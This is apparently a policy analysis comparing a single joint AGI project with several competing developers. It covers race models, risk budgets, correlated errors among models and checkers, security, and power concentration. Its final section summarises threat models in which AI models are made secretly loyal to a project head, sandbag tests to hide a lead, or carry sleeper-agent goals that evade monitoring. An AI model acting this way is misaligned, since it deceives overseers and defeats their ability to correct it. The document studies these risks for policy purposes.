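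Secrecy makes it harder for developers to hold back. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, and Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a delay before a rival can see a firm's progress. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to race ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. With two teams, and e and μ equal to 1, their model gives a 50% risk if the teams know nothing about capabilities and 67% if they know everything. Their teams choose only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can only respond by cutting corners. Firms that can respond later can instead hold back for as long as they see their rival doing the same. *Information Hazards in AI Races* also qualifies the older result. Actors compete less when they discover that they are far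 apart and more when they discover that they are close. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead is nearly enough to decide the winner. Under a risk budget, regulators would observe developers repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems to fit better.

Each lab in Gan's model brings its own computing power, so a merger that leaves two labs instead of three also reduces the industry's total. In reality, the merged company would control both labs' chips. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) allow for this in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by holding the industry's total resources fixed while the number of firms varies. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When there are more firms, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI is riskier when it arrives.

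Their model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but below the critical number they can also make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work alongside capability research. On this model, a joint project with several companies' computing power might be both faster and safer than any of those companies alone.

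### Race games with people and language models

The results so far come from equations, but in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simple race online. The 340 people who completed the game were paired as heads of rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. When it ended, the company in front won 100 units but risked losing everything it had earned. That risk grew with the proportion of Unsafe choices it had made, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

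Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. A rival's last move mattered more. In one of the main analyses, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

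The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players behind chose Unsafe more often when both players had just chosen Safe, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. In a simpler analysis, players ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. Fernández Domingos and Han say they found these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed.

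The experiment doesn't test whether competition makes people less safe, because every participant had exactly one rival. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. The results do somewhat support the idea that rivals respond to each other's moves, which Fudenberg and Koh's argument requires.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the proportion of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. In further races with three to five players, Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players. These results may reveal little about strategy, since a different, smaller model tested on the rules recalled them correctly 97% of the time but worked out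 the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The claim that more rivals cause more dangerous racing therefore still rests mainly on theory.

### Racing under a fixed budget

Developers in all these models decide for themselves how much risk to run, but a risk budget takes that decision away. If regulators can measure each developer's hazard and stop the developer when its share runs out, racing can't raise the total risk and can only reduce the benefit the world gets for it.

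Gan's formulas give an idea of how much racing matters. Suppose three labs share a risk budget of 40%, which is 0.51 in cumulative hazard. If they race with half of their computing power in research, they use up the budget after about 16 months, when they are 63% of the way to the final capability. They would then have to stop training and withdraw their most advanced models, since a model in use continues to add state hazard. If each lab instead put 5% of its computing power into research, all three would reach the final capability in about 33 months with the same cumulative hazard.

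A lab that expected the limit to hold would anticipate this. It would lose the prize if it ran out of budget before finishing, so its best steady pace would be the fastest one its share could sustain to the end. All three labs would then choose 5%, so a strict cap on risk would have much the same effect as a common rule on speed.

Real companies might still race because they also compete for smaller rewards along the way. Customers and investors choose between this year's models, and a company may prefer leading now to still being in the race at the end, years later. It may also expect regulators to let it continue after its share runs out. In either case, the company would spend its share on speed, and the world would get less capability for the same risk.

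A cap also gives developers more reason to hide risk, because any hazard a developer conceals lets it go faster than its rivals without using up its share. If each of three developers reported only half of its true hazard, a 40% risk budget would allow a real risk of 64%. As in Fudenberg and Koh's result on hidden capabilities, the temptation is greatest when rivals and regulators are slow to notice.

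Developers would also press for larger shares, because a larger share would let them move faster. A company near its limit could argue that stopping it would let a less careful rival take the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI have similarly made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. If regulators gave in, they would have to cut another developer's share or exceed the budget. A joint project would not compete with other developers for shares, although its leaders might still ask for a larger total budget.

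### Slowing the race without a merger

Labs in Gan's model can get most of the safety gain by following the common rule, without merging. Three separate labs under the rule take 69 months and incur a 6% risk. In the main version of the model, a merged lab with the same goals would choose the same pace, because it would also count the whole hazard and have no rivals. (Gan finds that labs would also slow to this pace if they published all their capability findings immediately.) A merger would reduce the risk further only if separate frontiers duplicate some of the hazard. The danger of racing is therefore a reason for a common rule, but not by itself a reason for a single project.

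A merger has one advantage over a common rule, which needs policing. At the coordinated pace, another month of delay removes only 0.25% of cumulative hazard, while a lab acting alone would accept the delay only if it removed at least 8.3%. Each lab could gain a great deal by secretly speeding up, so Gan expects a voluntary promise not to last. A merger removes this temptation among the companies that join, but like a domestic rule, it does not cover rivals in other countries.

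Theorists disagree about how much one company could achieve by slowing down alone. According to the University of Chicago article, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company credibly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds a weaker response. If one of three labs cuts its research to the coordinated level, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That 18-point drop is about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring.

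The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the closest thing the United States has to a common rule, does not limit the speed of development. It calls for each of the six companies that signed it to have internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the companies have since agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards in place a month later. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

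Gan estimates what such audits could achieve if they led every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. The labs would race harder in response, putting the remaining 75% into capability research and leaving none for customers. The risk would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule required the same safety effort. Gan's conclusion that the Accord won't slow the race is true in the model, but the audits would still cut cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.77, about as much as going from three racing labs to two. It is unknown whether real audits would increase safety work that much, and the model doesn't measure how well auditors do their job.

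Fudenberg and Koh recount that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September 2026, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Bueno de Mesquita explains this interest by arguing that an industry-wide rule relieves each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Critics suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the leading firms' profits. Both could be true, and publicly supporting a slowdown is much easier than accepting a limit with penalties.

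### Competition on safety

Competition can also make companies safer, because hospitals and banks want systems they can trust and may choose a developer with a good safety record. If customers could judge safety well, competing developers would have a commercial reason, which a monopoly would lack, to get more capability out of each unit of risk.

But customers mostly see ordinary failures, such as wrong answers and leaked data. They can't easily tell whether a company's next training run has a 1% or a 3% chance of producing a system that escapes control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace to its source, and that much of the harm falls on people who aren't customers. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose sales to a less cautious one. Several leading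 developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but the report finds little evidence of how well they work in the long term.

A catastrophe would hurt every firm's business equally, whichever firm caused it, so a firm can't gain much over its rivals by avoiding one. The market also appears to tolerate poor safety, since xAI reached the leading group despite the practices behind its failing grade.

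Market incentives can also change suddenly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a theoretical model of markets where a firm can drive out competitors by investing more than a certain amount in safety. The incentive to invest jumps at that point, and a firm that leaves the market invests nothing. Competition on safety probably reduces the everyday harms that buyers notice, but there is little reason to expect it to limit the risk of an AI takeover.

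A joint project would give up these benefits of competition and might not end the racing. Its teams could compete for computing power, promotion or credit for the next advance, while its member states pressed for early results. If the director promised the next big training run to whichever team finished first, the promise would reward speed, just as commercial leadership does. Each team would also have little reason to consider the danger its haste created for the others.

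The leaders of a joint project could at least change the rewards themselves, for example by assigning each advance to a single team or judging teams on their combined results. In Gan's model, removing the prize for speed while labs still ignore the danger to one another lowers cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.13. But leaders who have promised their governments quick results might keep their teams racing.

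## What several independent developers add: variety, outside checks and backup

The case for several developers is that any developer can be wrong. If there is only one, nobody else is in a position to notice its mistakes or to continue the work without it. Duplicated work and racing both count against having several.

### One failure or one success

A chain breaks if any link breaks, whereas an aircraft with two engines can usually land on one. Separate AI developers can resemble either the links or the engines, depending on the outcome in question. For an irreversible catastrophe, one failure is enough. If each of N developers independently has a probability p of causing one, the probability that at least one of them does is

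1 − (1 − p)^N.

For a discovery, such as a reliable way to train safe models, one success is enough. If each developer independently has a probability q of failing to make the discovery, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − q^N.

Suppose the whole industry trains its models in a way that has a hidden flaw. Each developer independently has a 30% chance of finding the flaw and adds a separate 2% risk of catastrophe from other causes. Going from one developer to three raises the chance of finding the flaw from 30% to 66%, and the risk from other causes from 2% to 5.9%. If leaving the flaw undiscovered adds a 10% risk for the world as a whole, the total risk is about 9% in both cases, because the better chance of discovery nearly offsets the added risk from other causes. If it adds a 20% risk, the total is about 16% with one developer and 12% with three.

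This example overstates the case for separate developers in one respect. A catastrophe at one developer harms everyone, but a discovery by one protects everyone only if that developer tells the others and they act on it.

### Parallel research

In 1961, the economist Richard Nelson made the classic argument for variety in research. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) retells Nelson's example of an air force that wants a new fighter and doesn't know which design will work. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months.

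| Strategy | Prototypes built, on average | Chance of finding a good design | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 1 | 40% | $90.0 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | 2 | 64% | $88.0 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | 3 | 78% | $90.8 million | 46 months |
| Up to three, one after another | 1.96 | 78% | $80.4 million | 66 months |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because with a second prototype the air force can often avoid completing a bad design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three at once is the best parallel strategy. Nelson concluded that people should be wary of condemning "the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

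The last row of the table is Scherer's objection that Nelson had left out the option of building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one, which is the slowest strategy but also the cheapest. This option matters a great deal under a risk budget, where hazard is the scarce resource. If each prototype were a frontier AI model with the same step hazard, building up to three in turn would use about a third less of the budget than building all three at once, for the same chance of success, though models already in use would add some state hazard in the meantime. A joint project could choose to build them in turn, while separate developers search in parallel unless someone makes them take turns.

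Scherer notes that working in sequence looks even better when each attempt teaches something useful for the next. Parallel work looks better when teams can learn from one another as they go, or when a second success would add value beyond the first. A second success probably would add value in AI safety, since developers could use several different safeguards together.

Nelson's earlier memorandum for the RAND Corporation, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), recommended running parallel projects in the early, cheap stages of development, particularly when the advance is large and nobody knows which approach is best. AI researchers can often test a safety method on small models, with little expense and little added hazard. It therefore makes sense to test many methods at once and narrow the choice before anyone trains a frontier model, and this testing doesn't require several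 frontier developers.

### Whether one project can keep variety inside itself

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, was a single project that pursued several approaches. According to Gosling's official history for the US Energy Department, the project's scientific committee considered four ways of producing material for a bomb in May 1942. It couldn't identify a front-runner, and since money was plentiful and the war might depend on the result, it recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that the committee later considered relying solely on the physicist Ernest Lawrence's electromagnetic method, but James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, persuaded it not to. In November the leaders cancelled the centrifuge and took the other three methods to full scale without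 building pilot plants.

Pursuing several methods at once turned out to be wise. Scherer notes that the ranking of which methods seemed most promising changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge was one of the two favourites, but it proved unworkable. The material for the Hiroshima bomb came from the other favourite, gaseous diffusion, combined with Lawrence's method. The project also developed two different bomb designs, and both worked.

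So a central project can preserve variety, at least when its leaders admit they don't know the answer. But the Manhattan Project's leaders could weigh what each plant produced. A bad safety method may give no comparable sign of failure, because a model that has learned to deceive its testers could look much like a safe one. There was also racing within the Manhattan Project. The institutions working on the different methods knew they were competing for selection, and Atomic Archive describes this competition as adding to the wartime urgency.

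After World War II, Los Alamos was the only US laboratory designing nuclear weapons until the government founded a second at Livermore, California, in 1952, partly because the physicist Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) explains that Livermore's job was to work on deliberately different designs, which would also reduce the risk of groupthink and blind spots. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Livermore's first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954. By 1955, Livermore's designs were beginning to succeed.

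The Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War, which led to smaller warheads and safer explosives. They also sometimes checked each other's work. In the best-known case, Livermore was developing an x-ray laser to be powered by a nuclear explosion, and Los Alamos showed that it was not feasible. *Warhead politics*, a thesis on the two laboratories, attributes their strategies partly to an informal rule against duplication and to congressional support for competition.

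Livermore is good evidence that useful rivals can exist inside one national programme. Livermore and Los Alamos worked for the same government, so variety doesn't require separate owners. It does seem to require separate staff who use different methods, and someone powerful who wants the second group to exist. The analogy is weakest on the consequences of mistakes. A failed bomb design usually produced a smaller explosion than its designers wanted, and a test showed that it had failed, whereas a frontier AI model that fails may cause the catastrophe that the second laboratory was supposed to prevent.

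A single programme can also lose its internal variety. The National Academies found that the US nuclear weapons laboratories had held no full design competition since the country stopped nuclear testing in 1992. A later study for a replacement warhead did have competing teams, but they could not criticise each other's ideas before presenting their final designs, and the process left deep resentment at the laboratories. The committee also worried that within a decade or so no designers with hands-on experience would remain, and it recommended that the laboratories build prototypes that would never enter service. Similarly, if only the joint project builds advanced AI models, independent checkers may gradually lose the skill to judge them.

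*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes ways to preserve disagreement within a national AI project. Each line of safety research would have its own team. Staff could raise safety concerns through a channel that had to resolve them, and a representative would protect their anonymity. The people who estimated risks would be separate from those who managed them. These rules are sensible, but the same leaders would still decide which teams to fund. The paper also suggests that teams could merge if one direction looked especially promising, and this might lead the project to settle on the wrong one.

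### How independent separate developers really are

The second formula, 1 − q^N, is reassuring only if developers fail independently. Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago, when they hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions together and accepting the majority's answer.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption behind this plan. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million test cases.

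Six of the programs made no mistakes, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If programs with failure rates this low had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of the cases eight programs failed at once. Drawing students from different universities didn't help, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. Some students, for example, independently made the easy mistake of forgetting that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero as well as when it is 180 degrees.

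*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers, using models from several companies and three programming languages. Two or more of the 48 working programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs calculated the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

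Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But most of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times by itself. The worst groups failed 419 times, because programs that shared a fault could outvote the one that was right. Variety therefore protected well against a mistake that only one developer made, but poorly against mistakes that several developers shared.

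AI models also tend to make the same mistakes when they answer questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement is natural, because some wrong answers are more plausible. But the wrong answers of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies, so variety may be hardest to find among frontier models.

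*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found the same tendency in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. The paper suggests this is because the companies train on much of the same internet text, use similar human feedback, and build on the same basic architecture.

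One way to express the problem is to ask how many independent opinions a group is worth. If k models have an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, three models are worth 1.7. The majority of the nine was right 72% of the time, whereas Kohli calculated that independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. The best single model did almost exactly as well as the panel. People seem to be more varied, since human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the questions.

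A model from another company adds more than another model from the same one, but not as much as one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models judging whether claims were true. This resembles a common method of AI oversight, in which one model checks another and people take agreement as a good sign. If two checkers miss false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss a false claim is

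p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Choosing the second model from a different family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 under one way of reading the models' judgements. Two checkers that each miss 30% of false claims would both miss 9% of them if they were independent, 16.6% at the higher correlation and 14.5% at the lower one. Halving each checker's miss rate would help much more, cutting the figure to 6.8% even at the higher correlation. When measured, shared misses changed even less with a different family, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

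Looking only at pairs of models can also make a large group seem safer than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but it measures the case that matters for backup, in which every model fails.

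Even when one developer finds the right answer, others may not recognise it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. The majority was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. A lone developer with the right theory of AI safety could likewise be outnumbered by competitors who all reached a different conclusion. A second developer is a useful check only if there is a way to establish who is right, such as an experiment that both sides accept.

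These studies measured programs and models. Companies might differ more in how they judge danger, but the experiment with students suggests that separate groups of people can share blind spots too. If developers are alike, another developer adds less danger than one formula predicts and less protection than the other predicts.

However, the two effects need not shrink together. The worst case for separate developers is that they all trust the same flawed technique and chance decides which attempts go wrong. Each developer can then still repeat most of the technique's risk, and none is likely to warn the others.

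### When everything depends on one project

A mistake by the leaders of a joint project would affect every frontier model. They might, for example, wrongly decide that a certain test can detect deceptive models, and a researcher who disagreed would have no rival company where they could try an alternative. Forethought points out that fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, whereas competitors have a reason to examine each other's systems. Official risk assessors could do some of this checking, though they might learn their methods from the project they assess.

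Commercial rivals can check each other only imperfectly, because they can test released products but usually can't see training data, internal models or records of safety incidents. Los Alamos and Livermore, by contrast, belonged to the same secret programme and shared the results of failed tests. Two teams with full access to each other's work might therefore catch more errors than three companies that guard theirs, as long as neither team can overrule the other.

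Poor management is a more ordinary danger. Progress in AI depends on many small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix a failing training run, so two organisations with the same computing power can get very different results. Forethought expects a centralised project to be more bureaucratic and possibly less innovative. Without a rival for comparison, the project's overseers would also struggle to tell whether slow progress was due to poor management or a difficult problem.

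Choosing among several developers could yield more progress for the same risk. Suppose developers' progress per unit of risk follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30% of the average. The best of three developers would then be about 25% above average, while a joint project of typical quality would be at the average. But finding the best one would require letting all three work, and the other two would use up part of the risk budget in the meantime. A regulator could reduce that loss by comparing them early, on less dangerous models, and then giving the best one a larger share of the budget. A joint project could compare its own teams in the same way, although its managers might be reluctant to find that a team they favoured was the worst.

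### Theft

Because one stolen frontier model may be enough to cause a disaster, security has to hold at every developer. Forethought gives several reasons to expect a single project to be more secure. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, perhaps fewer models to protect, and more money for defence than any one of several smaller projects. Close ties with the US government would also probably give it access to the best government security.

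Forethought also describes ways in which the advantage could disappear:

- A single project would be a more valuable target, so it might provoke more serious attacks. These might also come earlier, before its defences were ready.
- Some weak points multiply with the number of projects, but others, such as employees and buildings, multiply with total size. If the joint project grew much larger than the separate projects would have been in total, it could offer attackers more ways in.
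- The government could provide strong security to several companies or require them to pay for it themselves, and the companies might comply because so much money is at stake. New research might also make good security cheaper.

Forethought concludes that it is unclear how centralising AI development would affect model theft. A single project would probably reduce the spread of dangerous models to many groups, because its better defences would keep out most thieves. Forethought is less confident that a single project would keep models from China, which is among the most capable attackers and would have an especially strong motive to steal from the only Western project. It also acknowledges that its writers are not security experts, and that adequate security might turn out to be possible for one project but not for several.

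If thieves have an independent 10% chance of success against each of three developers, they have a 27% chance of stealing from at least one. Even if attackers tried harder against a joint project, it would be the safer choice as long as their chance of success stayed below 27%, nearly three times the figure for any single company. Thieves can also pick the weakest of several targets, and when developers are only weeks apart, the weakest one's model may be almost as good as the leader's. On balance, this favours one project over several companies that handle their own security, but the advantage is much smaller if the government protects all of them to the same standard. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop theft by well-resourced states without government help, which supports providing that help more than it supports merging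 the companies.

### Sabotage, outages and withdrawn models

Having several developers provides a backup against sabotage, which, unlike theft, can leave nobody with a working copy of a model. Suppose each of three developers has a 10% chance of being disabled by an attack or accident in a given year. If these risks are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%, compared with 10% for a single project. A backup also helps if a developer discovers a dangerous flaw in its model and has to withdraw it. With a single project, hospitals or cyber-defence teams that relied on the model would have no other frontier system to use.

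The actual difference would probably be smaller than a hundredfold. Separate developers may depend on the same chipmaker, data centres or software, so one event could stop them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can disable even carefully designed systems. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration damaged all three parts of a system, two of which were spares.

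The value of a backup developer also depends on what has stopped. If only research on stronger models stops, the main loss is time, and a world keeping to a risk budget may be able to accept the delay. An interruption to services people already rely on is more serious. A joint project could prepare for one by keeping an older model ready for use and storing copies of the current model at a second site, though each extra copy would give thieves another target.

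## How a single project concentrates power

The people who control a joint project might use it to take over a country or even the world, which would be a catastrophe even if the project avoided accidents and theft. Power-seizure risk is the risk that a person or small group uses control of advanced AI to take lasting, unaccountable power. In the extreme, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), almost all global power could end up with a single country, company or person. This could happen with any number of developers, but a single project probably makes it more likely. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's paper on merging the West's AGI projects, consider this risk the main argument against a merger.

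### How a merger could lead to a coup

Even dictators currently need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders, and workers to keep the economy running. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace all these people with systems that obey one person. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots that obey one commander would remove that protection. The commander might not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

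Hadshar and Davidson describe several ways in which a merger would concentrate power. The most direct is that it would remove rivals, leaving one project with more resources than any of the separate ones had and no one else in the West with comparable systems. Many groups with equally strong AI could check one another. But a group with far better hacking abilities than anyone else might find flaws in many military systems at once, then disable some and take control of others. In one of the coup report's scenarios, a president centralises AI development and reserves the best hacking tools for a few officials. When the legislature opposes him, he uses the tools to seize the army's robots and impose martial law. A rival developer with equally good AI might have found and fixed the same flaws first.

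A group without access to the army's robots could secretly build its own. Building a private army today takes many people and a lot of time, so someone would notice. According to the coup report, AI from a single project could eventually do more weapons research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. If robots also did the manufacturing, there would be no workers to raise the alarm.

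A merger also reduces outsiders' access to strong AI. Competition gives companies a reason to sell better models sooner, to more people and at lower prices, whereas a single project can keep its best models to itself without losing customers to a rival. Courts, journalists and opposition parties would then face a government with much better strategic advice than their own. In the coup report's scenario, a head of state uses exclusive access to AI to win elections by landslides, prosecute opponents selectively and stage a cyberattack that investigators blame on a foreign power. He declares an emergency and eventually dissolves the legislature. Seizing power this way doesn't require robot soldiers, and much of it might look legal until late in the process.

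The size of a project's lead in AI capabilities matters more than how long the lead lasts. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the project's leaders could get very far ahead of everyone else in the few months between a model's first internal use and its release. They could also hide their lead by telling their models to do badly on tests.

The project would probably also have closer ties to the government. Hadshar and Davidson expect the government to be more involved in each project when there are fewer of them, because there is only one president. These ties would give the project resources unrelated to AI and make the project and the government less independent of each other. A president could argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief. If developers train the AI to follow both the president and the law without settling which comes first, the AI might carry out an illegal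 order. AI might already have replaced the civil servants who would have leaked or refused such an order.

Replacing people with AI could also help a new ruler stay in power. Strikes would achieve little if AI did the work, and the ruler could replace even the allies who had helped with the coup. A government funded by AI revenue would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered, a problem political scientists have long observed in countries that depend on natural resources.

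### Secret loyalties

The remaining mechanism is that fewer outside experts could tell whether someone had tampered with the project's models. A model with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users but covertly works for one person, much as a spy does. The coup report describes how such a loyalty could spread from a laboratory to an army:

1. The head of an AI project replaces its researchers with AI systems that openly follow the head's instructions.
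2. The head orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. No human sees the work.
3. Each generation builds the loyalty into its successor.
4. The army buys weapons and communications systems that secretly loyal AI has designed or controls.

The army's own checks might come too late, because by then the systems would have had several generations to get good at passing them. The report's fictional example is Project Prometheus, a centralised American programme whose director fears that the Pentagon will misuse superintelligence. He makes all later systems loyal to himself on the advice of an AI that only he can consult. Combat robots eventually surround the White House on his orders.

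Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. In April 2025, the report described this kind of deception as basic, easy to discover and laborious to create. It expected better AI to make hidden loyalties harder to detect but also to improve the tools for detecting them, and it left open whether concealment or detection would improve faster.

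A secret loyalty would be easier to hide in an AI built by a single project. Outside auditors would have weaker AI than the project and would know less about how to create or find such a loyalty. The project could audit itself, but the systems doing the audit might share the loyalty they were looking for. Several developers with similar abilities could deploy systems that monitor one another. Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, but that should matter less here, since a loyalty that one company's leader inserts on purpose wouldn't normally appear in a rival's model. With several developers, the army could also buy from more than one supplier. If it relied on one, a single secret loyalty could affect all its systems.

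All these routes are hypothetical, and they assume AI well beyond what existed in 2025. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power isn't by itself a catastrophe, and that anyone predicting one has to explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail. Forethought's explanation is that rivals, voters, officials and auditors would all lose some of their ability to intervene. But it is less clear that armies and governments would hand over so much to AI before it was safe to do so.

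Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. Steckler writes about rogue AI, but the argument would also apply to the head of a company who had to defeat an army. It applies less to a president who already commands one, and a joint project run by a government would put strong AI within that president's reach.

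### The case against the One Ring

An older essay argues more generally against centralisation. It compares a single successful AGI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner enough power to dominate everyone else and corrupts people who try to use it for good. The essay describes itself as deliberately one-sided and accepts that centralisation may be inevitable or the best option available, for example because decentralised development could make it harder to maintain high safety standards.

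In the essay's explanation of corruption, most people behave fairly well partly because they need others' cooperation and have to answer to them. Someone with overwhelming power no longer does, so a leader who was trustworthy when appointed may not remain so. A single project would also attract people who want power for its own sake. Choosing a good director therefore wouldn't be enough, so governments would need institutions that could still restrain the director years later.

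The essay also objects to a project that never abuses its power, because everyone else would still live at its mercy, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. According to the essay, an international coalition would be better than one company or country, but it could still be illegitimate if citizens had not agreed to it. Several projects would reduce the concern, although they might collude, and three very powerful organisations would still be a great concentration of power.

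### Whether keeping developers separate would prevent it

Power could concentrate even if governments never merged any projects. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that if AI rapidly accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months could leave one company with systems vastly stronger than its rivals'. The police and army would then depend on that company's AI to protect them from that same AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says that nobody knows how fast or concentrated such a leap would be, and that a very fast and concentrated one can't be ruled out.

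One response is to keep several companies at the same level, but Cotra thinks this would be difficult and could increase the risk of AI takeover, since a close race leaves less time for safety work. Cotra prefers requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and training models to obey the law rather than the company. Outsiders would have to verify both. A risk budget may reduce the conflict between keeping companies level and giving them time for safety work, because a regulator that already limits every company's speed can keep them close together without making them hurry, provided it can hold back the leader.

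Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that the industry will naturally shrink to one project. Rising costs favour fewer developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Governments could limit a leader's advantage by making it sell rivals the weights (the trained parameters) of models that used a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. Hadshar and Davidson concede that the leader would remain hugely powerful.

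Having several companies may do little to restrain the government above them. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. More than half of that risk involves presidents, prime ministers or dictators. The most likely routes are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve a company leader alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. These figures combine gut estimates with a simple model that is also based on gut estimates, and their ranges are wide.

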